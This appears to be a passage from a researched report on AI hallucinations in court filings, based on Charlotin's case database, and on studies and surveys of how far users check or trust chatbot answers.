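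The French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It excludes cases where this was only alleged, apart from some that Charlotin includes as a judgement call. On 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) give earlier, smaller counts.

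| Date of count | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Courts wrote about 90% of the first 712 decisions in 2025, or fewer than two a day. The list grew nearly three times as fast in early 2026 and then at a roughly steady pace. Some additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

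Nobody knows how many court filings lawyers have prepared with AI. The 2,184 cases would be about 2% of 100,000 filings, or about 0.02% of 10 million. The list also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed.

### Why the cases keep coming

Queen and Zou found that the newest models seldom invent references, yet the number of new cases is not falling. Delay explains at least part of this, because Charlotin counts decisions, which come after the filings. In *Mata*, nearly four months passed between the brief and the fine. A ruling from October 2026 may therefore concern a brief from early summer, written with a model that was already old. How long courts usually take in these cases is conjecture, and so is the share of the count that delay explains.

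Lawyers also use tools that are less reliable than the best chatbots. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found that specialised legal research systems hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve documents before answering. Some lawyers may therefore have relied on a product sold for legal research. Free or outdated chatbots may account for many of the other cases, but this too is conjecture.

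Growth in use could outweigh a large improvement in quality. If the share of AI-assisted briefs with an invented case fell from 10% to 1%, but lawyers and people representing themselves filed twenty times as many AI-assisted briefs, the number of faulty briefs would double. TechRound reports that one in eight users of AI search tools surveyed by the British consumer group Which? used them for legal matters. But the survey covers only one point in time, so it doesn't show that AI-assisted filings have grown fast enough to keep the number of faulty briefs from falling.

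Better detection would raise the count even if the number of faulty briefs were falling. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, and Charlotin offers an automatic reference checker. How much better detection has affected the count is again conjecture. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persists despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

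### How users reply to answers

Mata's lawyer did question ChatGPT's answer, but he asked ChatGPT itself. Biswas and Lin studied how often ordinary users question an answer within the conversation. They used ShareChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users made public, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations gathered with users' consent. The latest chats date from October 2025. They paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs from about 98,000 conversations. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked.

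A language model sorted these responses. "Checking" meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?", and "challenging" meant disputing the answer or offering a different one. Everything else counted as accepting. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the time. A person reviewed 200 "checking" labels and 200 "challenging" labels and agreed with 89% and 92% of them, respectively. Nobody measured how many cases of checking or challenging the model missed.

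Uncertain wording in an answer made little difference. If users normally check 10 times for every 100 times they accept, the study's estimate implies about 11 checks after an answer with uncertain wording and about 18 after a refusal. Challenges also roughly double after a refusal. In the laboratory, by contrast, small changes of wording had large effects on reliance. The logs can't isolate the effect of wording because nobody assigned it at random and chatbots may hedge more on questions that users already doubt.

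The subject of the conversation predicted users' responses somewhat better than the features of the answer did, though neither predicted them well. Biswas and Lin looked at the 10% of longer conversations in which users checked and challenged answers most, questioning at least 70% of them. About 14% of conversations about technical help were in this group, compared with 5% of those about writing. One possible reason is that users can tell an answer is bad as soon as a program fails to run, but may take longer to notice a weak paragraph.

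Answers often gave users little to check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because a small audit found that a third of the detected appeals were false alarms. After correcting for these, about 16 answers still appealed to authority for every one that contained a web address. The collections may also have lost some links that users saw.

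A log shows what someone typed, and very different beliefs can lead to the same message. Suppose a chatbot tells three people that applications close on Friday, and each then asks for help with the form. One believes the date, another doubts it but plans to finish by Wednesday anyway, and the third has just confirmed it on the agency's website. All three count as accepting the answer. Someone who closes the chat after reading the date isn't in the data, whether they went to check it or trusted it. The study also didn't mark the answers as right or wrong, so it can't show whether 28.7% is too little scrutiny or too much.

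### What people say about trust

Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults in September 2025. According to TechRound, 51% used AI to search the web, and nearly half of these users trusted the information to a great or reasonable extent. The share was 65% among frequent users. Frequent use may convince people that the tools are good, or people who trust the tools may use them more. One in six users sought financial guidance this way and one in five sought medical guidance, but these figures don't measure trust, since people may well consult a tool on matters where they trust it less.

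BBC research from the same year, cited in the EBU and BBC report, found that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. The products of 2025 did not merit complete trust, since the broadcasters found major accuracy problems in a fifth of answers about news. Neither set of figures measures how many people check what they read. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted chatbots more opened fewer web pages, but some people who say in a survey that they trust AI surely still check a drug dose elsewhere.

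When Which? tested chatbots alongside its survey, it found errors in advice that people act on. The examples in its press release include a Copilot answer that passengers are always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled flight, and a ChatGPT answer that travel insurance is mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen area. ChatGPT was the only AI search tool for 37% of its users, so they had no second chatbot to check its answers against. It got the second-lowest score in the Which? test, but the following year it was the most accurate of the four chatbots that Forum AI examined.
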